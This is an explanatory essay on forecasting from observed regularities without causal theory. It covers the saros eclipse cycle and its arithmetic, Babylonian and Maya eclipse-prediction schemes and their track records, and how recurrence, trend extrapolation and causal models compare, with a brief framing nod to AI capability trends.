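# Forecasting from past regularity without a causal theory, from the saros eclipse cycle to AI capability trends

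## Eclipses, the saros period and the kinds of forecast

Forecasting from past regularity means predicting what something will do from the record of what it has done, without a theory of why it behaves that way. Eclipse prediction is one of the oldest examples. Babylonian astronomers of the last centuries BCE knew that an eclipse tends to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, and they predicted eclipses by counting forward from earlier ones. If they had a physical theory of why this worked, it has not survived. Astronomers now call the interval the saros, a name Edmond Halley gave it by mistake in the late seventeenth century (the Babylonian word it comes from stood for 3,600 years).

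People have since applied the same reasoning to earthquakes, computer chips and, in recent years, artificial intelligence, where researchers plot a measure of AI capability against time, notice that the points fall near a line, and extend the line. Eclipses are a useful first case because astronomers now know why the regularity holds, how exact it is and where it stops, so readers can compare the results of counting alone with those of a full explanation.

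### Why an eclipse needs a node

A solar eclipse happens when the Moon passes between the Sun and the Earth and its shadow reaches the ground. A lunar eclipse happens when the Moon passes through the Earth's shadow. Solar eclipses can happen only at new moon, and lunar eclipses only at full moon. Most months have both phases but no eclipse, because the Moon's orbit is tilted by about 5.1 degrees to the plane of the Earth's orbit. At most new moons, the Moon is too far above or below the Sun in the sky for its shadow to hit the Earth.

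The Moon's path crosses the Sun's apparent path at two points, the nodes. An eclipse can happen only if the Sun is near one of them when the Moon is new or full. The NASA astronomer Fred Espenak, in *Periodicity of Solar Eclipses*, puts the limit for a solar eclipse at about 17 degrees on either side of the node. The Sun moves roughly one degree a day, so it takes about 34.5 days to cross that zone. New moons are only 29.5 days apart, so at least one, and sometimes two, occur during every crossing. These crossings are the eclipse seasons. Their midpoints are 173.3 days apart, a little less than half a year, because the nodes move slowly westward while the Sun moves eastward.

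This gives a rough idea of when to expect eclipses, but they follow no simple short cycle. Of the gaps between successive solar eclipses from 2000 BCE to 3000 CE, 65.5% last six lunar months, 23.1% last five and 11.4% last one. Espenak finds no recognizable pattern in the order of these gaps, and successive eclipses are often of quite different kinds. A forecaster needs a longer interval that brings the Sun, Moon and node back to the same arrangement.

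### The arithmetic of the saros

Three kinds of month describe that arrangement. The synodic month runs from one new moon to the next and fixes the Moon's phase. The draconic month runs from one passage of the Moon through a given node to the next. The anomalistic month runs from one perigee, the Moon's closest point to the Earth, to the next and fixes the Moon's distance. The saros works because whole numbers of all three months add up to almost the same length of time.

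| Cycle | Length in days | Number in one saros | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synodic month | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.32 |
| Draconic month | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.36 |
| Anomalistic month | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.54 |

The Moon is new (or full) again 223 synodic months after an eclipse. It is also within 52 minutes of completing its 242nd return to the node, close enough for another eclipse, and within about five hours of completing its 239th return to perigee.

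The Moon's distance from the Earth averages 363,396 km at perigee and 405,504 km at apogee, according to Espenak's *Eclipses and the Moon's Orbit*. When the Moon is near, it looks big enough to cover the Sun and the eclipse is total, but when it is far away, a bright ring of Sun stays visible around it and the eclipse is annular. The five-hour difference is less than one per cent of an anomalistic month, so the Moon's apparent size hardly changes from one saros to the next. The Sun's apparent size hardly changes either, because 6,585 days is 18 years and about 11 days, which returns the Earth to nearly the same point in its orbit.

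An eclipse one saros later therefore arrives on schedule and also resembles its predecessor in size and duration. Espenak's *Catalog of Solar Eclipse Saros Series* (2008) gives examples. The total eclipse of 3 November 1994 lasted 4 minutes 23 seconds at its greatest point, with a shadow track 189 km wide. Its successor on 13 November 2012 lasted 4 minutes 2 seconds with a track of 179 km, and the next, on 25 November 2030, will last 3 minutes 44 seconds with a track of 169 km.

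The near-return of the Moon's distance also makes the forecast times more accurate. The table above uses average months, but a single synodic month can be about seven hours longer or six hours shorter than average, mostly depending on how near the Moon is to perigee when it is new. An interval that restored the phase and the node but not the distance would leave much of this variation in the forecast. Because the saros nearly restores the distance too, the irregularities at its two ends largely cancel. In Espenak's catalogue, the family that includes the 1994 eclipse spans 1,280 years, and the interval between neighbouring eclipses is never more than a few minutes shorter than 6,585 days 7 hours, and never longer than 6,585 days 8 hours 51 minutes. The saros therefore predicts the time of the next eclipse in the family, 18 years ahead, to within about an hour.

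The people who found the period had none of this arithmetic. The space scientist Duncan Steel (2001) points out in *Making Predictions* that modern astronomers start from precise month lengths and deduce the cycles, whereas ancient observers recognized the cycles in long records and deduced the month lengths from them. The period was just as reliable before anyone could explain it.

### Two leftovers

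The fit is not perfect, and the two small remainders have quite different effects.

A saros lasts about 6,585.32 days. In the extra 0.32 of a day the Earth turns through about 116 degrees, so the next eclipse of the family falls about a third of the way round the globe to the west. The actual shift varies around this average because the interval between eclipses varies slightly. The centre of the 1994 eclipse lay in the South Atlantic at longitude 34° W, that of 2012 in the South Pacific at 161° W, and that of 2030 will lie in the southern Indian Ocean at 71° E, each about 127 degrees west of the last. Three saroses, or 54 years and about a month, come to nearly a whole number of days and bring the eclipse back to roughly the same region. Espenak's *Panorama of Solar Eclipses of Saros 133* lays out its maps in rows of three for this reason, so that each column shows one part of the world.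 The extra fraction of a day affects where the eclipse can be seen, which matters to an astronomer who stays in one city, but it doesn't change the eclipse itself.

The other remainder is the 52 minutes by which the Moon falls short of the node. This is 0.036 / 27.21 of a draconic month, which corresponds to 0.48 degrees of a full circle, so each eclipse happens about half a degree further along relative to the node than the one before. These small shifts add up because they are always in the same direction, and an eclipse can happen only within a zone about 34 degrees wide. At 0.48 degrees per saros, crossing the zone takes about 71 eclipses, or about 1,280 years at intervals of 18.03 years. After that the new moon falls outside the zone and the family ends.

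Astronomers call such a family a saros series. Real series vary around the simple estimate because neither the Moon nor the Earth moves at a constant speed. Espenak finds that a series contains 69 to 87 eclipses and lasts 1,226 to 1,551 years, and that nearly three quarters of the series have 70 to 73 eclipses.

### The life of Solar Saros 133

The eclipses of 1994, 2012 and 2030 belong to Solar Saros 133, which has 72 members. It began on 13 July 1219, when the edge of the Moon's shadow touched the Arctic and the Moon covered about 3% of the Sun's diameter. Each later eclipse passed a little further south and covered more of the Sun, reaching 17% in 1237, 30% in 1255 and 97% by 1417. These first twelve eclipses were all partial. The central part of the shadow first reached the Earth in 1435, in the first of six annular eclipses. The 1544 eclipse was a hybrid, annular along part of its track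 and total along the rest. The first fully total eclipse of the series, in 1562, lasted 41 seconds.

Totality then grew longer for almost three centuries, reaching 6 minutes 50 seconds on 7 August 1850, when the axis of the Moon's shadow passed almost through the Earth's centre. It has been getting shorter since. The last of the 46 total eclipses will occur near the Antarctic in 2373. Seven partial eclipses will follow, each smaller than the one before, and in the last, on 5 September 2499, the Moon will cover 3% of the Sun's diameter.

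A forecaster who only adds 223 months to each known eclipse would do well for most of those 1,280 years but go wrong at both ends. Adding 223 months to the 2499 eclipse gives another in September 2517, but none will occur. The forecaster would also have missed the eclipse of 1219, because it had no predecessor to count from. On 1 July 2011 the Moon covered just under 10% of the Sun's diameter over an empty stretch of ocean between Africa and Antarctica. Espenak (2011), in *Eclipses During 2011*, thought this eclipse might go unseen. It was the first member of Saros 156, so adding one saros to every earlier eclipse would not have predicted it, even with a perfect list.

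The history of one series does not determine the course of another. NASA's *Saros Series Catalog of Solar Eclipses* lists 69 eclipses for Saros 156, which runs to the year 3237. Of these, 52 are annular and none are total. Saros 133 has the same period but includes 46 total eclipses. Saros 0, which began in the third millennium BCE, is more unusual. It progressed from partial eclipses to a total one and then to annular ones, returned to partial eclipses for three cycles, and then produced the 45 annular eclipses that make up most of the series.

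These failures matter less than they might, because the first and last eclipses of a series are slight. In the *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* (2006), Espenak and Meeus found thirteen partial eclipses in 5,000 years in which the Moon covered no more than 0.5% of the Sun's diameter, and every one was the first or last of its series. Anyone who records the sizes of eclipses as well as their dates can also see the end of a series coming. In the last four eclipses of Saros 133, the Moon covers 43%, 29%, 16% and 3% of the Sun's diameter, so a forecaster who knew no astronomy could still expect the series to end. The start of a series can't be predicted this way, because there are no earlier members to measure.

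A second period, the inex, can fill that gap. Espenak describes it as an interval of 358 synodic months (about 20 days short of 29 years) that leads from an eclipse in one saros series to an eclipse in the next. The eclipse of July 2011 came one inex after a Saros 155 eclipse in July 1982. In the 1950s the eclipse scholar van den Bergh extended a nineteenth-century catalogue of 8,000 solar eclipses from 1208 BCE back to 1601 BCE by adding and subtracting whole numbers of saros and inex periods.

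All of this depends on the lengths of the months, which are nearly constant and more stable than most things people try to forecast. The average synodic month grows by about 0.2 seconds in a thousand years and the draconic month by about 0.4. By Espenak's figures, the half-degree shift per saros was 0.453 degrees around 3000 BCE and will be 0.490 in the year 4000, a change of 8% in seven thousand years.

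### Recurrence, trend, cause and test

The saros count is a recurrence forecast, which predicts that an event will repeat after a period observed in the past. Business forecasters use the same technique and call it the seasonal naive method. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, gives the simplest version, in which the forecast for next January is whatever happened last January. According to the chapter, no other method can do better if each observation depends only on the one a full cycle earlier, plus random noise. Eclipses come close to meeting this condition, but they differ from the previous cycle mostly by a small, steady drift rather than by random noise.

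Trend extrapolation is a forecast that a quantity will go on growing or falling as it has so far. Unlike a forecast from a cycle, it doesn't require anything to recur. The forecaster measures the average change per step and keeps adding it. Armstrong (2001) reviews the evidence on such methods in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* and identifies their underlying assumption as continuity, meaning that the variable will behave in future as it has in the past. This assumption is stronger than it looks, as an example Armstrong borrows from Mark Twain shows. Twain noted that the lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years and calculated that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three quarters long.

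A causal model, by contrast, computes a forecast from the factors that the forecaster believes produce the outcome. Espenak made his eclipse catalogues this way. He calculated the positions of the Sun and the Moon from theories of their motion and found when the Moon's shadow falls on the Earth and when the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon. Steel reports that the best lunar theory in the nineteenth-century style, completed by the mathematician Ernest Brown, had 1,500 separate terms, and that the computer version current when Steel was writing had about 7,000. He says the recorded pattern is enough to predict roughly when eclipses are due, but plotting the track of totality to within a fraction of a mile requires a very complete account of the Moon's motion. The calculations also show when each saros series begins and ends.

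A single forecast can combine these types, however. Espenak's predictions rely on a very successful causal model, but their largest uncertainty comes from small changes in the speed of the Earth's rotation. For future dates, he estimates these changes by extrapolating from current values and the long-term effect of the tides.

The durations of the Saros 133 eclipses allow a direct comparison of the three approaches. From 1904 to 1994 totality shortened from 6 minutes 20 seconds to 4 minutes 23 seconds, an average loss of 23.4 seconds per saros. Suppose that in 1994 one forecaster assumed later eclipses would last as long as that year's, and another assumed the decline would continue. The last column gives the durations from Espenak's causal model.

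| Eclipse | Recurrence forecast | Trend extrapolation | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 0 s | 4 min 2 s |
| 2030 | 4 min 23 s | 3 min 36 s | 3 min 44 s |
| 2103 | 4 min 23 s | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 57 s |
| 2193 | 4 min 23 s | 0 min 6 s | 2 min 53 s |

One eclipse ahead, extending the trend is much more accurate than assuming no change. Eleven eclipses ahead, the trend predicts almost no totality, but totality will actually last nearly three minutes, and assuming no change is more accurate. This is partly because each eclipse in the series comes about 11 days later in the year than the last. Around 2103 the date reaches early January, when the Earth is nearest the Sun and the Sun looks largest and is hardest to cover. After that the Sun looks slightly smaller at each eclipse, which helps the decline in duration level off and, for a while, reverse. The durations from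 1904 to 1994 show no sign of this. Armstrong likewise thinks that judging whether a trend will bend requires knowledge of the subject rather than statistics on the series.

The usual way to check in advance whether a method like the second forecaster's is safe is a backtest, in which one makes forecasts from the early part of a record and compares them with the later part. This guards against the common error of trusting a formula because it matches the data used to build it. Such a formula can still forecast badly, so *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, a companion to Armstrong's chapter, warns against choosing a model by how well it fits that data.

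The backtest would have been falsely reassuring here, since a trend measured from 1904 to 1958 predicts the durations of 1976 and 1994 to within two seconds. A longer record would have shown that the trend in duration changes direction. Between 1670 and 1760 totality lengthened by about 26 seconds per saros, and a forecaster who extended that line would have expected nearly nine minutes in 1904 instead of the actual 6 minutes 20 seconds. A backtest can only test how a method handles the forecast lengths and kinds of change that the record already contains.

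### Growth by doubling

The eclipse trend above is a straight line: the same amount comes off each time. Many quantities in technology, and most of those in AI forecasting, grow instead by a constant factor. The convenient way to describe such growth is by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If *d* is the doubling time in months, then

quantity after *t* months = starting value × 2^(*t*/*d*).

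A quantity with a doubling time of six months quadruples in a year and grows 16-fold in two. Its growth curves upward on an ordinary chart but forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. Two measurements are enough to estimate the doubling time, *d*. For example, a quantity that has grown eightfold in 24 months has doubled three times, so *d* is eight months.

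Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the doubling time *d* when they predict how large a quantity will be in a given year. Over four years, a six-month doubling time multiplies the starting value by 256 and an eight-month one by 64, a fourfold difference. Forecasts of when the quantity will reach a given size are less sensitive. Growth by a factor of about a thousand takes ten doublings, which is 60 months at the faster pace and 80 at the slower, a difference of 20 months.

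Armstrong is wary of long-range forecasts that multiply in this way, and recommends damping them by assuming that growth slows further into the future. He cites a test by Gardner and McKenzie on 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics, in which damping improved accuracy substantially, especially at long range. He is even more sceptical of forecasts that assume acceleration, where the growth rate itself grows. In the eight studies he reviewed, an acceleration term improved accuracy in one and reduced it in five, though he notes that none of the eight covered a situation where one would expect acceleration to help.

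## Lunar eclipse prediction at Babylon

In the seventh century BCE, scholars at the Assyrian court watched for lunar eclipses because they read them as omens, often about the king. They knew that lunar eclipses tend to come six months apart and sometimes five, but they had trouble predicting when a five-month gap would occur. A scholar who counted forward in six-month steps from the last eclipse would predict eclipses well for a few years, until one came a month early.

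The five-month gap occurs because six lunar months last 177.2 days, while the Sun passes a node every 173.3 days. Each six-month step puts the full moon about four days later relative to the node. After seven or eight full moons at this spacing, the next one falls so far past the node that the full moon a month earlier is closer to it. The Assyrian rule gave the correct gap lengths but not when the five-month gaps would occur. Predicting those requires a longer period over which the whole pattern of gaps repeats, and astronomers at Babylon had one in the saros.

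### Thirty-eight possibilities in 223 months

The historians of astronomy Brack-Bernsen and Steele (2005), in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, show how little arithmetic the Babylonian solution needs. It deals in eclipse possibilities. On each passage of the node, the full moon closest to it is a possibility, whether or not anyone at Babylon can see an eclipse that night. If *a* of the gaps between possibilities within one saros last six months and *b* last five, then

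6*a* + 5*b* = 223.

Several pairs of whole numbers satisfy this, such as 33 and 5, or 28 and 11. Five-month gaps are occasional, so the natural choice is the pair with the fewest of them, 33 and 5, which gives 38 possibilities. With modern figures, 6,585.32 days divided by 173.31 is also almost exactly 38.

The five short gaps, spread as evenly as possible, divide the 38 possibilities into groups of 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8. Each group begins after a five-month gap and continues in six-month steps, so a group of eight takes 5 + (7 × 6) = 47 months and a group of seven takes 41. Three groups of eight and two of seven make 223 months, after which the pattern repeats.

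On clay, the result was a grid with 38 rows and one column for each saros. The table below shows a few rows from the modern reconstruction. (Astronomers count a year 0, so the year they write as −746 is 747 BCE.)

| Row | First saros | Second saros | Third saros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 Feb 747 BCE | 17 Feb 729 BCE | 27 Feb 711 BCE |
| 2 | 2 Aug 747 BCE | 12 Aug 729 BCE | 23 Aug 711 BCE |
| 8 | 30 Jun 744 BCE | 11 Jul 726 BCE | 21 Jul 708 BCE |
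| 9 | 25 Nov 744 BCE | 6 Dec 726 BCE | 16 Dec 708 BCE |
| 10 | 20 May 743 BCE | 31 May 725 BCE | 11 Jun 707 BCE |

Each column lists the eclipse possibilities in order. The second group begins at row 9, five months after row 8. Each row is one saros series.

The arithmetic fixes the pattern of gaps but not its starting point. Someone had to use the record of observed eclipses to decide which eclipse possibility began the first group. The scheme then gave every later date. It marks 38 of the 223 full moons in a saros, about one in six, as nights to watch. It works as a list of warnings, because many of those nights bring no eclipse visible at Babylon.

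Historians can't say exactly when this began. A tablet with eclipse observations from at least 604 to 576 BCE also lists the months between them when an eclipse was possible, spaced as the scheme requires. Brack-Bernsen and Steele conclude from this that the scheme was in use by about 575 BCE. Three other tablets come from a large compilation that probably ran from 747 to 315 BCE. It had the full grid layout and included predicted times for eclipses that nobody observed. Its early predictions are weaker evidence, because a later compiler may have calculated them afterwards to fill the empty cells. Another tablet that arranges eclipse possibilities in saros columns is known as the Saros Canon.

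### Four centuries of hits, then revisions

John Steele reconstructed the scheme's track record in *Eclipse Prediction in Mesopotamia* (*Archive for History of Exact Sciences*, 2000). Every lunar eclipse visible at Babylon from 747 to 341 BCE falls on one of the scheme's dates. The first exceptions were two very small eclipses, in 340 and 322 BCE. Babylonian astronomers moved the scheme's anchor sometime between about 279 and 249 BCE, and again around 200 and 110 BCE.

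Not all of those four centuries count as forecasting. If astronomers set up the scheme around 600 BCE using records that went back to 747, its agreement with the earlier eclipses shows only that they fitted it well. The scheme fails at the eclipse of 30 June 773 BCE when extended back before 747, which hints that they did this. Brack-Bernsen and Steele argue that astronomers with systematic records from that time would probably have aligned the scheme to include that eclipse. It is safer to count only the years from about 575 to 341 BCE, which still gives 13 saroses of forecasts without a missed visible eclipse.

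A rough calculation shows why the scheme lasted so long and eventually failed. From one full moon to the next, the Sun moves about 31 degrees relative to the node. The Moon enters the Earth's full shadow only if the Sun is within roughly 10 to 12 degrees of a node, a zone 20 to 24 degrees wide. That leaves a margin of 7 to 11 degrees. Each saros shifts the Sun's position by about half a degree, always in the same direction, so a scheme that starts at the far edge of this margin should last 14 to 22 saroses, or about 250 to 400 years. One that starts in the middle should last about half as long. After that, the scheme omits some full moons inside the zone and lists the full moon a month away instead.

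This also explains why the first missed eclipses were slight. In an eclipse that has only just entered the zone, the Moon grazes the edge of the Earth's shadow. The two were 18 years apart, which fits two early members of one saros series, and counting from earlier eclipses can't predict a new series.

The first revision came some 60 to 90 years after the first miss, perhaps partly because small eclipses are easy to overlook, especially on nights when nobody expects one. Up to 341 BCE the scheme had missed nothing visible, so its users could not have foreseen the change by counting its successes. They could still repair the scheme without knowing about the drift, by seeing which eclipses now fell outside it and moving the five-month gaps to fit.

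### Predicting the hour

To predict whether a lunar eclipse would be visible from Babylon, an astronomer needed to know the hour as well as the right full moon, because a full moon is above the horizon only at night. The astronomer could also get the hour from the saros, by taking the time of the earlier eclipse and adding the hours by which the period exceeds 6,585 days.

The simplest rule predicts an eclipse by adding 6,585 days and 8 hours to the time of an earlier one. Steele gives a time of 5.70 hours for an eclipse in 537 BCE, so the rule predicts 13.70 hours for its successor in 519 BCE. Modern calculation gives 13.82, a difference of about seven minutes. Starting from an eclipse in 729 BCE at 9.80 hours, the rule is off by about 40 minutes. The error varies because the excess over 6,585 days isn't constant. For lunar eclipses in this period it ranges from about 6 to 9 hours, so a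 fixed 8 hours can be wrong by well over an hour and a half.

Babylonian astronomers knew that the excess varied, and two of their rules for it survive. One is a list of numbers on a broken tablet, BM 45861, given in *uš*, a unit of four minutes. The numbers rise in equal steps from 95 to 140 and then fall back, completing the cycle in 18 entries, a pattern historians call a zigzag function. The excess thus goes from 6 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes and back, changing by 20 minutes a year.

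Brack-Bernsen and Steele describe how an astronomer could have built this list from timed eclipses alone. The excess stays roughly the same from one member of a series to the next. It tends to be long at one possibility and short at the next, but between possibilities about a year apart it changes by only about 20 minutes. The astronomer could therefore split the 38 possibilities into two sets of 19, odd and even, and fit a zigzag to each. The two sets correspond to the Moon's two nodes, though an astronomer could separate them without knowing that. Nineteen doesn't divide into convenient numbers, which is probably why the list uses 18.

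The other rule comes from a collection of procedures on the tablet TU 11. On the reading that Brack-Bernsen and Steele consider most probable, it is

time of new eclipse = time of old eclipse + 4 hours + one third of the night,

with 6,585 whole days added to the date. Babylonian tables gave the night as 8 hours at midsummer and 16 at midwinter, which exaggerates the real difference at Babylon. The rule therefore gives an excess of 6 hours 40 minutes in midsummer, 8 hours at the equinoxes and 9 hours 20 minutes in midwinter.

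The rule works because the length of the night and the excess of the saros both follow the time of year, not because long nights lengthen the saros. Most of the variation in the excess comes from the Sun's apparent speed, which changes through the year as the Earth's distance from the Sun changes. The length of the night was a convenient stand-in, and Babylonian astronomers already had tables of it.

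The TU 11 rule needs no adjustment as eclipses shift through the seasons, because the forecaster looks up the night length for the month in which the eclipse falls. Its users may not have noticed this advantage over the zigzag list. Each saros is about 11 days longer than 18 years, so the eclipses in any row of the grid gradually move through the seasons, and the zigzag list goes out of date because its starting point is fixed. At its best, the list is within about 40 minutes of the true excess, but six saroses from its starting point the error has roughly doubled. Brack-Bernsen and Steele also constructed a zigzag from the TU 11 rule and found that it fitted well for only about eight saroses before it needed a new starting point.

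The slippage has also helped to date the zigzag list. Next to the eclipse of 6 February 747 BCE, one tablet has the number 100, which would mean 6 hours 40 minutes if it is an excess. That is a midsummer value, whereas the TU 11 rule gives between 8 and 9 hours for a February eclipse. By 531 BCE, the eclipses in this row had slipped to June. From this and two similar numbers in other rows, Brack-Bernsen and Steele tentatively suggest that astronomers worked out the numbers around 531 BCE and that somebody later copied them beside the much older records.

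*Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares surviving predictions with modern calculations. Of 40 lunar predictions, more than half matched eclipses in which the Moon entered the Earth's full shadow. Most of the rest matched penumbral eclipses, in which the Moon passes only through the outer, partial shadow and the dimming is hard to see. For the full-shadow eclipses, the predicted starting time was typically wrong by just over an hour.

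Some of that hour came from the starting data, since Babylonian timings of observed eclipses were typically accurate only to about half an hour. The rules for the excess added their own error. Whenever observers saw an eclipse, they recorded the measured time, so the next forecast in the series could start from an observation. This kept the forecasts from getting worse, but they show no sign of improving over the roughly seven centuries of the Late Babylonian period.

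### The saros alongside a mathematical theory

The lack of improvement is surprising, because during those centuries Babylonian astronomers developed a far more powerful theory for calculating the Moon's behaviour. The saros was one of the foundations of this theory, and *Studies in Babylonian Lunar Theory* (Britton 2007) begins its study of the theory's empirical elements with the saros. The theory came in two versions, which historians call System A and System B. Both used columns of numbers that rise and fall by fixed rules to track separate parts of the motion of the Sun and Moon, and then combined the results.

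The astronomical diaries, in which Babylonian observers recorded what they saw in the sky, nevertheless continued to give eclipse times derived from the saros. The evidence is that the predicted times are for the beginning of an eclipse. The mathematical theory gives the time of exact full moon, near the middle of an eclipse, so an astronomer using it would have had to subtract half the eclipse's expected duration. Apart from one doubtful column on a single tablet, no Babylonian method for computing durations survives. An astronomer using the saros didn't need one, because observers recorded when each eclipse began, and adding the saros's excess over a whole number of days to that time gave the beginning of the eclipse one saros later.

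This suggests why the diarists may have kept the older method. It gave observers the quantity they wanted from records they already had. It was also well established, since astronomers were calculating eclipse times probably before the theory's main column for the length of the saros existed. That column wouldn't have been enough on its own, because it was calculated as if the Sun moved at constant speed, and no preserved text contains the correction needed to get a true saros length. None of this proves why the diarists stayed with the saros, and they may have done so out of habit.

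Babylonian astronomers treated the planets in much the same way. Gray (2009), in *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy*, studied tablets that collected old observations to predict the events of one coming year. For each planet, the astronomers went back by a period after which its motion nearly repeats and copied out what observers had seen then. The periods aren't exact, so the dates needed corrections of the same kind as the saros excess. These corrections were some days and sometimes a month. Gray calculated them from modern theory and found that the dates in Babylonian almanacs differed from the old records by very nearly those amounts.

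*The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* (Steele 2025) reports that historians of science still disagree about whether Babylonian astronomy was theoretical or only fitted numbers to data. Brack-Bernsen and Steele describe the TU 11 rule as an early step in theory-making, because it connects the excess to something else that varies. Mesopotamian texts rarely discuss what makes an eclipse happen, but *Late Babylonian reflections on the planets as the cause of eclipses* (Ossendrijver 2025) examines two that do. The saros rules described above make no use of such a cause and require only dates, times and the length of the night.

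### Simple methods on modern eclipses

*When Old Meets New* (Sferdian and Frincu, 2019) tests how well simple ancient-style arithmetic, though not the 38-row scheme, can predict the world's eclipses from 2020 to 2100. The program starts from one eclipse and the neighbouring dates on which the Moon crossed its nodes, then repeatedly adds average synodic and draconic months. It predicts a lunar eclipse whenever a full moon falls within 1.13 days of a node crossing.

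With modern values for the months, the method predicted 167 of the 185 lunar eclipses and gave 19 false alarms. It did somewhat worse on solar eclipses. With the Babylonian month lengths from Systems A and B, it still predicted 159 of the lunar eclipses, with 24 false alarms. The draconic month in these systems is about nine seconds too short, and such errors add up to only a few hours over 80 years. An older Babylonian value of 27⅓ days is nearly three hours too long, which puts the count outside the margin within a year, and with that value the method scored worse than a forecast of no eclipses.

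These scores slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Sferdian and Frincu chose the 1.13-day margin to balance misses against false alarms on the same eclipses they were predicting. But the count includes faint penumbral eclipses that Babylonian observers would hardly have noticed, so some of the misses wouldn't have mattered to them.

They also used standard statistical methods to predict the next intervals between eclipses from past intervals alone. The methods did best at predicting the next lunar eclipse anywhere in the world, but even then the error was about 21 days either way, and it grew sharply for predictions further ahead. Since lunar eclipses happen only at full moon, a forecast with that error is of little use. The methods failed to find the regularity in the intervals, whereas the Babylonian grid has the 223-month repeat built in.

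### The Maya eclipse table

Astronomers in Central America independently made similar forecasts. The Dresden Codex, one of the few surviving Maya books, contains a table for predicting solar eclipses. It covers 405 lunar months, nearly 33 years, and lists 69 new moons spaced five or six months apart. Maya calendar specialists expected that an eclipse might be visible on 55 of these dates, and the other 14 kept the spacing regular.

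The table's length is odd because 405 months is not a good eclipse period. Justeson and Lowry (2025), in *The design and reconstructible history of the Mayan eclipse table*, trace it to the 260-day calendar cycle that the Maya used for divination, since 405 lunar months differ from 46 of these cycles by only about three hours. They think the specialists first had a plain table of lunar months and later adapted it for eclipses.

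The predictions would soon have failed if the last date of each table had become the first date of the next, as earlier scholars assumed. After 405 months, the new moon falls 1.67 days later relative to the node than it did at the start, and an eclipse can be visible in Maya territory only within about 11.8 days of the node. After one restart, four of the dates marked for possible eclipses would lie too far from the node, and eclipses would be possible on three of the filler dates. After a second restart, the last date in almost every run would be outside the limit.

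Justeson and Lowry propose that Maya specialists started each new table before the old one had finished, usually at month 358 (the inex) and occasionally at month 223 (the saros). A restart at month 358 moves the new moon about 2 hours 20 minutes relative to the node, and a restart at month 223 moves it about 10 hours 10 minutes in the opposite direction. Four restarts at month 358 and one at month 223 produce a net shift of under 51 minutes in 134 years. On this account, the Maya corrected their table on a regular pattern before the drift could cause misses, whereas the Babylonians moved their anchor only after eclipses had begun to fall outside the scheme.

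The calculation shows that such a procedure would have worked. In the histories that Justeson and Lowry reconstruct, successive tables cover every solar eclipse observable in Maya territory for about 700 years. But they selected those histories for their agreement with the eclipses, and 21 different sequences of tables pass their tests. Only one table survives, probably starting in 1083 or 1116 CE, so the resets cannot be traced from one table to the next. The best support within the surviving table is the position of month 358, the only date exactly in the middle of an unbroken run of possible eclipses. A specialist who knew nothing about nodes could therefore have recognized it as a good place to restart.

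## Solar eclipse prediction at Babylon and in Greece

Babylonian astronomers predicted solar eclipses with the same arithmetic they used for lunar eclipses. In each saros they listed 38 new moons, five or six months apart, just as they listed 38 full moons. Brack-Bernsen and Steele think astronomers almost certainly developed the method for lunar eclipses and then extended it to solar eclipses by analogy. The analogy works for dates but not for visibility, because the same solar eclipse can be total in one city and not visible in another.

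### Why the observer's position matters

In a lunar eclipse the Moon goes dark, and everyone on the night side of the Earth sees this at the same moment. Steel estimates that diligent observers in one country could in principle record about 60% of all lunar eclipses over a long period.

In a solar eclipse nothing happens to the Sun. The Moon passes in front of it for some observers and not for others, because the Moon is close enough that its place in the sky depends on where the observer stands. Astronomers call this displacement parallax. If the Moon is *D* Earth radii away and at an angle *z* from the point overhead, it appears lower in the sky than it would from the Earth's centre by an angle *p*, where approximately

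sin *p* = sin *z* / *D*.

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. At that distance, its displacement from where it would appear from Earth's center is zero when it is overhead and about 57 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) when it is on the horizon. The Moon's disc is about 31 arcminutes across, so two people in different places can see it nearly two Moon-widths apart relative to the Sun at the same moment. A difference of about one width is enough for one person to see a total eclipse and the other to see none.

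The Earth turns an extra 116 degrees over each saros, so observers in Babylon either see the next eclipse of a series from a different angle or are on the night side.

### Sixty-one Babylonian predictions

Steele's *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* compares 61 solar predictions with modern calculations. Every one matched a solar eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. Almost half of these eclipses would have been visible at Babylon if the Sun had been above the horizon. The predicted times were typically wrong by just under two hours.

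Every eclipse season contains at least one new moon, and the new moon nearest the node always produces a solar eclipse somewhere on Earth. A correctly aligned list of these new moons will therefore always match eclipses. Steele considers the perfect score a remarkable achievement, but this geometry makes it easier than it looks. A full moon must be closer to the node to enter the Earth's full shadow, which is why only a little over half of the lunar predictions matched eclipses of that kind.

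The score is evidence that astronomers kept the list well aligned, though not perfectly. Carman and Evans (2014) note in *On the epoch of the Antikythera mechanism and its eclipse predictor* that the reconstructed scheme continued some series after they had ended, so some of the solar eclipses on its list never happened anywhere. The 61 surviving predictions happen to include none of these.

The list also left out real eclipses, because two solar eclipses sometimes occur a month apart as the Sun passes a node. A saros has about 43 solar eclipses on average, five more than the scheme includes. The omission mattered little to astronomers at Babylon, because the eclipses in such pairs are nearly always slight and visible only at high latitudes.

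Most of the listed dates brought no visible eclipse at Babylon. If about half of the predicted eclipses could be seen from the city's latitude, and the Sun was up at Babylon for half of those, about one in four was visible there. This figure is rough because observers recorded measured times in place of the predictions for eclipses they saw, so the surviving predictions are mostly of eclipses that nobody at Babylon saw.

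Parallax probably also explains part of the timing error. In the morning it shifts the Moon's apparent position eastward, the way the Moon is already moving, so the eclipse begins earlier than it would if seen from the Earth's centre. In the afternoon it makes the eclipse later. An astronomer who predicted an afternoon eclipse by adding about eight hours to the time of a morning one therefore included the morning's shift, although parallax has the opposite effect in the afternoon. Later figures by Steele, which Carman and Evans report, fit this explanation. The average error was 1.31 hours for full-shadow lunar eclipses, 2.01 hours for solar eclipses that reached Babylon's latitude and 3.55 hours for solar eclipses that nobody at Babylon could have seen at any time of day.

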